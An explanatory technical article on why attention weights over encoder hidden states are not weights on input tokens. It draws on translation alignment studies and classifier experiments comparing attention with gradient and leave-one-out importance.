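# Why attention over hidden-state positions is not attention over input tokens

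## What an attention weight is a weight on

Attention combines information from different positions in a text. The network holds one vector for each position, assigns each vector a non-negative weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds up the weighted vectors. These vectors seldom represent single words, because an earlier part of the network has computed them, in many models from the entire text. Since each position has one weight and holds one word, people who build or study language models have often shaded the words of a text by weight and taken the darkest to be the ones that drove the output. How informative the shading is about the words depends on how much the earlier computation has blended them. Researchers have tested this on translation systems, text classifiers and large language models.

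### From tokens to a weighted sum

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers it has learned for that vocabulary item. We write x_i for the token at position i, and also for its embedding when the difference doesn't matter. At this stage, no token has influenced any other. An encoder then turns the n embeddings into n hidden states, h_1 to h_n, one for each position. Position three now has both a token, x_3, and a state, h_3, which are easy to confuse because they share an index. We say that mixing has occurred if information from other tokens has entered the state at a position.

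Attention comes after the encoder. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built it for a system that translated English into French. Before producing each French word, the system computes a score for every English position:

e_i = v · tanh(W_1 h_i + W_2 q)

Here v, W_1 and W_2 are learned parameters. The query q is a vector for whatever the model is working on at that moment. In translation it is the state of the decoder, the part of the network that produces the output, just before the next word; in question answering it represents the question. A classifier that handles a single text may have a learned constant there, or nothing. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weights give a context vector c, which the rest of the network uses:

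α_i = exp(e_i) / Σ_k exp(e_k)

c = Σ_i α_i h_i

This is additive attention. The other common variety is scaled dot-product attention, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the core of the transformer, the architecture of BERT and of current text generators:

e_i = q · k_i / √d

The key k_i is a linear transformation of h_i, and d is its number of components. The division keeps the scores from growing with d. Very large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish and training stalls. A transformer also applies another linear transformation to h_i to produce a value, which it then multiplies by the weight.

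Neither formula contains x_i. *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that attention is typically a distribution over the model's internal representations, which do not encode only the token with the same index.

### What each encoder lets in

How much information from other tokens can enter h_i depends on the encoder. At one extreme, the encoder projects each word separately. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used such an encoder for contrast, h_i = ReLU(W x_i), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each state depends only on its own token, so with this encoder it does no harm to treat attention to a position as attention to its token.

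A convolution computes each state from a small window of neighbouring tokens. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) trained a version that joins the outputs of a three-token and a five-token window, so h_i can depend on at most five tokens. Treating a weight on h_i as a weight on token i can therefore be off by at most two tokens in either direction. Each further convolutional layer of width five extends this range by two tokens on each side.

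Most of the early experiments on attention as explanation used a bidirectional recurrent network. It runs through the text twice, once from each end, and carries a running state along:

f_i = F(x_i, f_{i−1}), b_i = B(x_i, b_{i+1}), h_i = [f_i ; b_i]

The forward half f_i can hold information about every token up to i, and the backward half b_i about every token from i to the end, so the joined state can depend on the whole text. (F and B are usually LSTMs, recurrent units with learned gates that control how much of the running state survives each step.) Information about a distant token has to pass through every step in between, and recurrent networks tend to represent recent inputs better, so Bahdanau and colleagues expected each state to hold the whole sentence with a strong focus on the words around position i. In the same paper, which introduced attention, they describe α_ij as the importance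 of the state h_j, but they also slip from state to word by suggesting that it can be understood as the probability that output word i is a translation of source word x_j.

Transformers have no recurrence, and their feed-forward steps work on each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. In each layer, every position forms a query from its own state, scores the states of the previous layer, and receives a weighted sum of their values. Several attention heads do this in parallel with different learned matrices. In the encoder of the original transformer, every position can draw on all positions. In a text generator, a mask restricts each position to itself and the ones before it. Attention in the first layer runs over embeddings, so its weights still refer to single tokens. From the second layer on, it runs over states that already mix information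 from different tokens.

Residual connections in a Transformer help preserve information about the original token. They add each step's input to its output, so a layer computes LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)), where LayerNorm rescales the result. The earlier vector carries forward unless something cancels it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the vector at a position, leaving the rescaling aside, as the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. But they avoid calling it an embedding because they believe parts of it often serve tokens at other positions, and they saw hints that some components erase what earlier ones wrote. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly describes what an attention head adds as a blend of relevant information from other tokens. A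 plain recurrent encoder has no residual connection around it. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, added one to an LSTM to keep its states closer to their words.

### A three-token example

Suppose an encoder mixes three tokens linearly:

h_1 = 0.6 x_1 + 0.3 x_2 + 0.1 x_3

h_2 = 0.3 x_1 + 0.4 x_2 + 0.3 x_3

h_3 = 0.1 x_1 + 0.3 x_2 + 0.6 x_3

Each hidden state holds more of its own token than of any other. If the attention weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, multiplying each state's row by its weight shows where the context vector comes from.

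| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through position 1 (weight 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Through position 2 (weight 0.1) | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Through position 3 (weight 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.52 |

Position three has an attention weight of 0.8, but token three's share is only 0.52. Of the 0.8, 0.48 goes to token three and 0.32 goes to its neighbours. Token three gets the other 0.04 of its share through positions one and two. Although those two positions have equal weights, token two's share is nearly twice token one's because token two is next to the position with the large weight.

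Token two makes up 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 of the three hidden states, so its share of the context vector is between 0.3 and 0.4 whatever the attention weights are. If each word is shaded by its attention weight, the second word could appear anywhere from blank to black while its share changes by at most 0.1.

In matrix form, the token weights are the attention weights multiplied by the mixing matrix M, whose rows are the three rows above. If M is the identity matrix, there is no mixing and the two sets of weights are the same. If all the rows of M are equal, every position holds the same blend and the attention weights do not affect the token weights. Real encoders fall between these two cases. For a model with many layers, one can multiply the matrices of successive layers, though this has its own difficulties.

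Real encoders contain nonlinear operations such as gates, tanh functions and rescaling, so fixed coefficients like 0.6 and 0.3 are only an approximation around one particular text. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, compute such an approximation from gradients. They measure how strongly a hidden state responds to a small change in each input token, then divide by the total over all tokens to get each token's contribution. Even a good approximation of this kind divides a state into separate shares for each token, but the state at "good" in "not good" may hold information that belongs to neither word alone. The attention weights also depend on the tokens. Changing x_1 changes h_3, which changes the score of position three, so a token can affect the output by shifting the weights even if it contributes little to the weighted sum.

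An attention head's output also depends on the size and direction of the vectors being weighted. A large weight on a short vector can add less than a small weight on a long one. *Contribution Weights* (2026) documents that language models place a large amount of attention on the first token although it contributes very little to the output. Mixing cannot explain this, at least in a text generator whose mask hides later tokens, because the first position has no other token to draw on. Brunner and colleagues show that the weights may also not be unique. Each head in BERT works with vectors of 64 components, so once a text is more than 65 tokens long, infinitely many sets of weights can give exactly the same sum. Both problems are reasons to doubt that a weight measures even the importance of its hidden state, and both would remain if encoders did not mix information between tokens.

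### The argument and its two conclusions

Jain and Wallace first proposed the objection from mixing as a guess about why their recurrent models behaved as they did. The objection has five steps.

1. An attention layer multiplies α_i by h_i, or by a vector made from h_i.
2. The encoder has computed h_i from x_i and from other tokens.
3. So α_i scales everything in h_i, whichever token it came from, while x_i also reaches the sum through other states and under their weights.
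4. Reading α_i as the importance of x_i therefore needs a further premise: h_i carries mostly x_i, and little of x_i travels through other positions.
5. Neither the definition of attention nor the usual training guarantees that premise.

Tutek and Šnajder write that anyone who interprets a model through attention assumes that the weight on word t faithfully measures that word's importance, whereas in a recurrent model the weight applies to the word in context. They also explain that training optimizes a classifier to predict the correct label and does not require it to keep information about its input, so it will probably discard whatever the label does not require. Brunner and colleagues found that many studies make the same assumption without justifying it. Some of these studies draw lines of attention from word to word. Others add up the attention that a position receives over several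 layers, although that position may hold a different mixture of inputs in each layer.

The steps support a weak conclusion, that a weight on h_i is not by definition a weight on token i. This follows from the architecture of any encoder that mixes positions at all, so it needs no experiment. Attention weights could still be an excellent guide to tokens in practice. If the off-diagonal entries of M were all 0.01, the weak conclusion would be true but would not matter in practice.

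The weight on a hidden state may still be informative about token i. The architecture determines which tokens *can* affect a state, but not how much they do. A recurrent network whose every state can depend on every word might still learn to pass each word through almost unchanged. Only experiments can show how much mixing a trained model does, and there are reasons to expect either a lot or a little. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, remark that an input word typically affects its hidden state noticeably. They also took attention weights from a trained LSTM and imposed them on a simpler model that processes each word in isolation. The weights improved that model's performance, which would be hard to explain if they were unrelated to the words at their positions.

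What an attention weight is a weight on may also differ from word to word within one sentence. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) reports that in transformers the states of low-information words vary more from sentence to sentence than those of high-information words, which suggests that they accumulate more context. A weight on the state at "waste" in a film review might then mostly reflect that word, while a weight on the state at "of" might mostly reflect the surrounding words.

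If an experiment finds that attention doesn't match token importance, there are two possible explanations. The weight may be a poor guide to the importance of the state, or the state may be a poor stand-in for its token, which is the problem of mixing. Serrano and Smith separate the two by testing the importance of the attention layer's own inputs and ignoring everything before that layer. They call this the lowest standard that attention might be expected to meet.

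### Measuring the importance of a token directly

Testing the strong conclusion requires a score for each token that is not based on attention weights. Researchers use two standard scores of this kind, which they call measures of feature importance.

Gradient importance is the rate at which the output changes when the embedding of a token changes slightly. Meister and colleagues use the length of the gradient, divided by the total so that the scores sum to 1:

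g(x_i) = ‖∂ŷ/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂ŷ/∂x_k‖

where ŷ is the model's prediction. In the three-token example, if the prediction is a fixed linear function of c and the attention weights stay fixed, this formula returns exactly 0.17, 0.31 and 0.52. Jain and Wallace take the gradient with respect to the vocabulary entry of the word that actually occurs, without the division, and they too hold the attention weights fixed while they do it. Their gradients therefore miss any effect a token has by changing the weights.

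Leave-one-out importance is how much the prediction changes when a token is deleted and the model is run again. Jain and Wallace measure this change by total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If deleting a word takes a two-class prediction from 0.9 positive to 0.6 positive, the word scores 0.3. With this measure, the encoder's output and the attention weights can change after the deletion. Meister and colleagues apply both measures to hidden states as well as to tokens, so they can test separately whether attention agrees with the importance of each.

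Gradient and deletion measures can disagree. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, distinguish sensitivity, how much the output would change if the input changed, from saliency, how much the word that is actually there affects the prediction. A plain gradient measures sensitivity. In the example, zeroing out token two's embedding while holding the weights fixed changes the prediction by 0.31 times what that embedding contributes along the direction the output depends on. This change can be zero even when the gradient is large. Deleting a word may produce a text unlike anything in training, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Deletion also underrates words that repeat the same evidence, since removing one of two words that would each have sufficed can leave the output unchanged. Jain and Wallace decline to treat either measure as ground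 truth, though they find that the two usually agree with each other better than attention agrees with either.

To compare a list of attention weights with a list of importance scores, several of the experiments use Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings. It takes every pair of tokens and checks whether both lists put them in the same order (a concordant pair) or in opposite orders (a discordant one):

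τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.4 means that the two lists agree on the order of 70% of pairs and disagree on 30%. Meister and colleagues use τ-b, a variant that adjusts the denominator for tied pairs, which are common when a model sets most weights to exactly zero.

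Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, which matters for long texts. The film reviews in Jain and Wallace's data average 179 tokens. A text of that length has 15,931 pairs, and the most important word appears in only 178 of them. Most of the other pairs compare words that hardly affect the prediction, so their order may be close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that this noise could lower the overall correlation even if attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words. They reply that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, but that agreement is not lowered as much.

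## Translation models whose attention falls one word off

Gradient and deletion scores come from the same model as the attention weights, and both have their own problems. Translation lets us check attention against something outside the model. A bilingual reader can say which German word an English word translates, so we can see whether the largest weight falls on that word. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) ran a similar check on six recurrent translation models, using a separate program instead of a bilingual reader to match the words. In five of the models, attention mostly agreed with the program's matches. The sixth translated well, but its attention seemed to fall one position away from the right word.

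### Why people read attention as alignment

Word alignment links each word of a translation to the source word or words it translates. The statistical systems that came before neural ones depended on alignment. They treated it as a hidden variable and used it to estimate how likely one word was to translate another. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the term when they introduced attention, calling their scoring function an alignment model. They plotted the weights for four sentences as grids of English words against French words. Most of the large weights lay on the diagonal, and the exceptions followed French word order. When the model translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", it put the weight on "Area" first, then "Economic", then "European".

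*Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) also treats attention as alignment. It calls the weights "alignment weights" and prints them next to gold alignments, the reference links that researchers use to judge an aligner. Koehn and Knowles mention work that used attention to pick which source word to look up in a bilingual dictionary, then combined the dictionary's word choices with the network's. If attention is one word off, the dictionary returns the translation of the wrong word.

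### Six translators and a separate aligner

Koehn and Knowles used systems that the University of Edinburgh had built to translate German, Czech and Russian to and from English. For the comparison, they used fast-align, a statistical program that learns from translated text which words correspond and has no access to the network's weights. They ran it on the systems' training data, then had it align each source sentence with the translation the network produced.

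Koehn and Knowles computed two scores. The match score is the share of output words whose largest attention weight falls on the source word that fast-align links to them. The probability mass score is the average attention weight on the linked source words. The networks work on pieces of words but fast-align works on whole words, so Koehn and Knowles added the weights of a source word's pieces and averaged the weights across an output word's pieces. They left out output words that fast-align didn't link to a source word.

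| Direction | Match score | Probability mass |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In Koehn and Knowles's German–English example sentence, every alignment point appears to be off by one position. The two scores don't measure how far off each miss is, so we don't know what share of the remaining 85% were off by exactly one word. Fast-align's own mistakes may account for some of the shortfall in the other five rows, but they can hardly account for the first row, because the same program agrees with attention on 77.2% of words when the direction is reversed.

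Koehn and Knowles called the German–English result an outlier, though they had seen equally large divergences with other training data. They knew of no intuitive explanation for it. Earlier in the discussion, they noted that a bidirectional recurrent network uses the whole sentence to represent each word, but they did not connect this to the shift.

### How a neighbouring state can supply the word

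Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification*, suspected that a model can learn an off-by-one attention pattern if the encoder passes the relevant information to neighbouring states.

To produce "house" when translating the German sentence "das alte Haus brennt" ("the old house is burning"), the decoder needs information about "Haus", the token x_3. The forward half of the encoder carries that information into the state at "brennt" one step later, and the backward half carries it into the state at "alte".

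Suppose the decoder puts a weight of 0.9 on position four. The context vector is then mostly h_4, which holds information about both "Haus" and "brennt". The layers that turn the context vector into an English word can learn to use the part of h_4 that came from the preceding word. Training adjusts the encoder, the scoring function and the decoder together, and the loss depends only on the English words produced, so no term in it rewards putting the weight on position three.

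Attention can be one word off at every position without affecting the translations. One encoder might store at each position just the word there, h_i = x_i, while another stores the previous word, h_i = x_{i−1}, and puts the last word at the end-of-sentence marker. A decoder for the second encoder can get exactly the same context vectors by moving all its weights one place to the right. It then produces the same translations with the same loss, but a reader who shades the source words by weight will shade the wrong word every time. In the mixing matrix M, the ones have moved from the diagonal to the entries beside it, and multiplying the attention weights by M puts the weights back on the right words. An encoder that processes each word separately can't implement this delay, but a recurrent network can because it carries a running state.

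The trained system was presumably messier than this, and the argument doesn't explain why attention shifted in the German-to-English model but not in the English-to-German one. Chance in training may be part of the reason. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) discouraged recurrent models from attending to the aligned words. In some of these models, attention fell one or two positions off the known alignment, and other training runs of the same models ended up with different arrangements.

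Tang and colleagues tested their suspicion by removing the encoder. They trained transformers whose decoder attends directly to the embeddings of the source words, together with information about word order. If mixing in the encoder spoils the alignment, these models should align better. The measure was the alignment error rate. For a set A of links from the model, a set S of links that annotators consider sure and a larger set P that also includes possible ones, it is

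AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

so that 0 is perfect. On 508 German–English sentence pairs the error fell from 0.43 to 0.41 without the encoder. On 900 Chinese–English pairs it rose from 0.43 to 0.46. Tang and colleagues concluded that the effect was not clear-cut.

I don't think this counts heavily against the mixing explanation. Removing the encoder also changes what attention has to do. The models without an encoder spread their weights over more source words, which Tang and colleagues interpret as compensation for the missing context, and wider spreading can hurt alignment by itself. These models also translated worse. Their German-to-English BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, was 29.5, compared with 32.6 for the models with an encoder. The comparison also included only transformers, not a recurrent system with the shift that Koehn and Knowles had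 found.

The decoder could also cause the shift, without any mixing in the encoder. It is recurrent too, so it could pick up a source word one step early and carry it in its own state until it writes the translation. The two explanations predict the same attention weights where the languages share a word order, but different weights where the order differs. In "Ich habe das Haus gesehen" ("I have seen the house"), a decoder writing "have" should attend to "habe". The weight will instead be on "das" if the encoder delays words by one position, or on "gesehen", the source of the next English word, if the decoder picks words up early. Koehn and Knowles do not break their results down in this way, so mixing is still the likely explanation of their case but has not been demonstrated.

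### Aligned words and influential words

Even a perfect alignment score would not show how much each source word affects the output. Koehn and Knowles note that a system translating a verb may also attend to its subject and object, since these can determine which meaning is right. Bahdanau and colleagues' first plots show a model attending to both words of "the man" to translate "the" as "l'", which it needed to do because the form of the French article depends on the noun. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) reports more generally that attention follows alignment closely in some cases and in others also includes context words that influence the translation. Scoring attention against word alignments would count the weights on those context words as errors.

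Conversely, a source word may be correctly aligned with the next English word but contribute little to predicting it, because the English already written makes that word nearly certain. For example, a translator hardly needs the German to produce "gentlemen" after "ladies and".

So a match score of 78% doesn't mean that attention identifies the most influential word 78% of the time, and a low score alone doesn't show that attention is uninformative about influence. The German–English result is harder to explain as attention to useful context, because that context would not lie exactly one position off for every word in a sentence. Koehn and Knowles did not run the direct test, which is to delete source words. If the neighbouring state carries the aligned word's information, deleting that word should change the translation a lot, even though its own position gets little weight.

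### What transformer translators added

Transformer translators align badly for reasons that have little to do with mixing. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) trained a German–English transformer from five different random starts and compared its attention with human alignments. They found that heads in different layers follow different words. When the decoder has just received "a" and is about to write "student", heads in early layers put their weight on "ein", the source of the word just received, and heads in later layers put theirs on "Schüler", the source of the word to come. Early layers scored against the coming word will therefore be off by one step in the output, even though no word has moved in the encoder.

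A second source of error was ignoring the length of the vectors. An attention head adds up the vectors α_i f(h_i), where α_i is the attention weight on state h_i and f is the learned transformations the head applies to each state. Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the weight α_i with the length ‖α_i f(h_i)‖ and took the source word with the largest value. The error rate of the best layer fell from 47.7% to 41.4% for the word about to be written, and from 29.8% to 25.0% for the word just received. Much of the improvement came from tokens such as the end-of-sentence marker, which tended to get large weights but had short vectors.

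In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) explain what the weight on these tokens might do. Their model often attended to the end-of-sentence marker or the final full stop, which accounted for 60.6% of the alignment errors in the best layer when they scored the word about to be written. In most training runs, the marker's value vector was almost zero (in one run, the full stop's was instead). When such a token gets a large weight, almost nothing from the source enters the sum. The residual connection still carries the decoder's own state forward, so the prediction depends on the English already written. For example, when the model predicted "gentlemen", the weight went to the final tokens and the prediction was sensitive to "ladies".

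Across the test set, 49.1% of prepositions and similar words had more than half of their attention on the final tokens, compared with 6.8% of numerals. That fits the explanation, since a preposition can often be predicted from the words before it, while a number has to come from the source. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà set the weights on the final tokens to zero and took the largest remaining weight, alignment improved more than it had with vector lengths.

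| Method (best layer) | Error, word about to be written | Error, word just received |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 47.7% | 29.8% |
| Vector lengths (Kobayashi and colleagues) | 41.4% | 25.0% |
| Weights without final tokens (Ferrando and Costa-jussà) | 39.3% | 23.5% |

For comparison, fast-align has an error rate of 28.4% on this task, and GIZA++, an older statistical aligner, 21.0%.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that attention weights largely explain the model's predictions even though they fail as alignments. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that the total weight on the final tokens indicates how much the model relies on the source. To measure that reliance, they added a little noise to the embeddings of either the source or the English already written, and recorded how much the output probability varied. Most of their evidence that this measure matches attention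 comes from one example sentence. Knowing how much the model relies on the source also doesn't tell us which source word it relies on, which is where mixing would matter.

### Speech and current language models

More recently, *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared the decoder's attention with the relevance of the input and, separately, with the relevance of the encoder's states, in systems that transcribe or translate speech. Attention captured about 50% of the input's relevance and at best 52–75% of the states' relevance. We would expect the higher figure for the states if the encoder mixes its input. But attention still misses at least a quarter of the states' relevance, and mixing before the attention layer can't explain that part.

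Current language models translate without a separate encoder. The source text is part of the prompt, and the same attention heads run over the prompt and the translation. In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) found a small number of heads in every model they studied that link source tokens to their translations. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing random others had little effect. But a head's output includes everything in the states it attends to, so this result doesn't show that the heads matter only because of the aligned words.

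Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, use such heads in a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. The system waits if the attention peak for the next word lies too far beyond the source text that has arrived. They chose the eight of the 336 heads in Google's Gemma-4 E4B that best matched word alignments from another language model. For German, Chinese and Italian, the peak of these eight heads fell on the aligned source token 90.4% to 93.5% of the time. With all 336 heads, the figure was 65.8% to 68.5%. Some of the other heads do not align words. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that concentrate on the name of a language or a colon in the prompt.

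The eight heads are mostly in the later layers. By then, many earlier layers could have mixed information from other tokens into each state, yet the heads' attention still peaks at the right position. So mixing doesn't have to move attention off the aligned word. However, Fuxa and Macháček selected these heads for this property, and on average only about 17% of the attention went to the source text, with most of the rest on other parts of the prompt.

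A head can also attend to the expected word without affecting the translation much. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied how four models use context to resolve ambiguous words, across 50 linguistic phenomena. A head's average attention to a relation between two tokens did not necessarily relate to the model's performance. They suggest that the models have developed redundant heads, so several can do the same job.

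## Attention over recurrent states compared with attention over single words

Text classifiers allow a cleaner test of mixing than translation models do, because an experimenter can replace the encoder that mixes words with one that doesn't and keep the task and the type of attention layer the same. When Jain and Wallace made this comparison in 2019, the attention weights agreed only loosely with the importance of the words at their positions when the encoder was recurrent, and much better when it processed each word separately. We would expect this if mixing is the problem, but part of the better agreement follows from how the importance scores are calculated.

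### The same tasks with two encoders

The recurrent encoder was a bidirectional LSTM (BiLSTM), and the other encoder was the per-word projection h_i = ReLU(W x_i). Both passed their states to the same kind of additive attention layer. The table gives the average Kendall's τ between attention weights and gradients for some of Jain and Wallace's datasets. For datasets where they report each class separately, the table gives the value for the first class.

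| Dataset | Task | τ with gradients, BiLSTM | τ with gradients, per-word encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Sentiment of sentences | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | Sentiment of film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| AG News | World or business news | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes | Diagnosis from hospital notes | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | Acute or chronic, from hospital notes | 0.42 | 0.81 |
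| CNN | Questions about news stories | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI 2 | Questions needing two facts | 0.17 | 0.84 |

On the newsgroup posts, the BiLSTM's attention weights and gradients put 54% of word pairs in the same order, barely better than chance. With the per-word encoder, they agree on over 82% of pairs. The τ between attention and leave-one-out scores, which come from deleting words, was also higher for the per-word encoder than for the BiLSTM, by about 0.375 on average.

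Jain and Wallace suspected that the problem came from computing attention over hidden states "which are influenced (potentially) by all words" and presenting the weights as if they referred to the original words. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, found the same pattern when they repeated the gradient comparison on five prediction tasks with hospital records, most of them several thousand words long. The average τ ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the LSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the per-word projection.

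Some of the most striking rows are weaker evidence than others. The per-word encoder classified about as well as the BiLSTM but answered questions markedly worse, so the bAbI and CNN rows compare a better model with a worse one. The newsgroup row is weaker because the BiLSTM hardly needs its attention weights on that dataset. When Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained it with equal weights on all positions, its F1 score fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. (F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right; 1 is perfect.) If a model does almost as well with equal weights, training is unlikely to make its attention weights informative, whether or not its encoder mixes words. Equal weights lowered performance more on the IMDB reviews and the hospital notes, and the gap between the encoders is still large there.

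### Agreement that follows from the arithmetic

Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed when they computed gradients because they wanted to know how much the output would change if a word changed slightly but the weights did not. Readers of a text shaded by attention weight have roughly the same question. For the per-word encoder, we can work out the effect of this choice exactly.

In a two-class model, the output layer has a vector θ and computes a score z from the context vector:

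z = θ · c = Σ_i α_i (θ · h_i)

The prediction is σ(z), where σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. With the weights fixed, the word x_i can reach z only through its own state h_i. Jain and Wallace's gradient measures what happens when the embedding of the word grows or shrinks slightly. Under the projection ReLU(W x_i), the state then grows or shrinks in the same proportion, so the gradient score is

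g_i = σ′(z) · α_i · |θ · h_i|

The slope σ′(z) is the same for every word in the text, so it can't affect the ranking. The rest of g_i is the attention weight multiplied by how strongly the word's state affects the decision. So when we correlate α_i with g_i, we correlate the weight with a multiple of itself.

Under this formula, even random weights would produce substantial agreement between the gradient and attention rankings. Suppose the weights were unrelated to the words but varied over the same range of ratios as the other factor, |θ · h_i|. For any two words, both factors are larger for the same word half the time, and the gradient ranking must then match the attention ranking. Otherwise, the factor with the larger ratio between the two words determines the gradient ranking, and half the time that factor is the attention weight. The rankings therefore agree on three quarters of all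 pairs, which is a τ of 0.5. If the weights vary more widely than the other factor, τ is higher. When the logarithms of both factors follow normal distributions, a spread about 1.6 times as wide for the weights is enough for a τ of 0.65, the value for IMDB.

For the BiLSTM, changing x_i can change every state:

g_i = σ′(z) · |Σ_j α_j (θ · Δ_ij)|

where Δ_ij is the rate at which state j changes as the embedding of word i grows. The weight α_i now multiplies only one term of a sum. If every state responded to x_i in exactly the same way, the weights would drop out altogether, because they sum to 1, and τ would be about 0. This is the case in which all rows of the mixing matrix M are equal.

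The correlations for the per-word encoder are high mostly because a word in such a model can affect the output only in proportion to its weight, so they don't show that its attention has found the right words. They do reflect a real guarantee that a word with almost no weight has almost no influence. The BiLSTM removes that guarantee because a word can also affect the output through the states at other positions. This mixing would lower the correlation, and on SST it does fall, from 0.69 to 0.40. But the size of the drop doesn't measure how much mixing there is, since Jain and Wallace trained the two models separately. A BiLSTM that happened to learn flatter weights would have a lower τ even if its states had stayed close to their words.

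The gradient still contains the factor α_i when the attention weights can respond to the change. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, derived the gradient for a classifier with a single attention layer directly over word embeddings. One part of their formula describes the change in what the word contributes, the other describes the change in the attention weights, and both are multiplied by α_i. They suggest that this explains some of the correlation between attention and gradients, but warn that it may not hold for deeper models.

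Leave-one-out scores look like a way around the problem, because nobody has to decide what to hold fixed. Jain and Wallace note that these scores give comparable results. But in the per-word model, deleting a word leaves the other states as they were and scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to 1 again. The context vector then moves by

c′ − c = α_i / (1 − α_i) · (c − h_i)

Leave-one-out lets the attention weights change, but the deleted word's own weight is still a multiplier, so a word with a tiny weight gets a tiny score. The gap of 0.375 is therefore partly built in, for the same reason as the gap in gradients. Lopardo and colleagues reached a similar result for LIME, a method that removes many random sets of words and fits a linear model to the changes in the prediction. For long texts, the leading term of a word's LIME score contains the word's attention weight multiplied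 by its value vector.

The second factor in the deletion formula measures how far the word's state lies from the average c, so a word with a large weight can have a leave-one-out importance close to zero if its state is near c. Weight and leave-one-out importance can therefore differ even in a model with no mixing.

### Noise from words that hardly matter

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, use the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" to illustrate how far unimportant words can distort Kendall's τ. One method gives the first six words scores rising from 0.01 to 0.06 and gives "great" a score of 1. Another gives the first six words the same scores in reverse order and gives "great" 0.8. Both methods pick out "great", but they rank 15 of the 21 word pairs in opposite orders, so τ is −0.43. Pearson's correlation, which compares the sizes of the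 scores and not just their order, is 0.99.

Jain and Wallace give two reasons to doubt that noise from unimportant words alone lowered the BiLSTM's correlations. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agree with each other despite the noise. Both encoders also process the same unimportant words, so noise alone should have lowered the per-word encoder's correlations too.

The formula for g_i weakens this answer. In the per-word model, the attention weight multiplies every word's gradient. If "the" has twice the weight of "of" and their states affect the decision about equally, "the" also has twice the gradient, although neither word matters to the prediction. This multiplication puts even unimportant words in a consistent order, which protects the per-word correlations from noise that can still affect the BiLSTM's.

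Agreement among other importance measures is a better control, and later work has tested it more widely. In *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared attention with LIME and several gradient-based methods on five datasets. In BiLSTM classifiers, the other measures had an average τ of 0.43 with one another and only 0.18 with attention. On film reviews, LIME and integrated gradients had a τ of 0.65 with each other, but 0.20 and 0.22 respectively with attention. LIME deletes words, while integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, so their agreement is unlikely to come from a shared formula. Jain and Wallace's answer holds up here, because the other measures rank words similarly in texts full of unimportant words and attention ranks them differently.

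The same control fails for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The other measures had an average τ of only 0.11 with one another, less than their 0.17 with a score based on attention. A low correlation with attention is therefore not evidence against attention in particular, since the other measures don't agree with one another either. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, the later version of this work, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show a sentence for which most methods highlight roughly the same words although their average τ is 0.01. They recommend giving up rank correlation as a test of attention. They also got similar results with Pearson's correlation, so shuffled ranks among words with scores near zero don't fully explain the disagreement.

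### Less mixing in the same encoder

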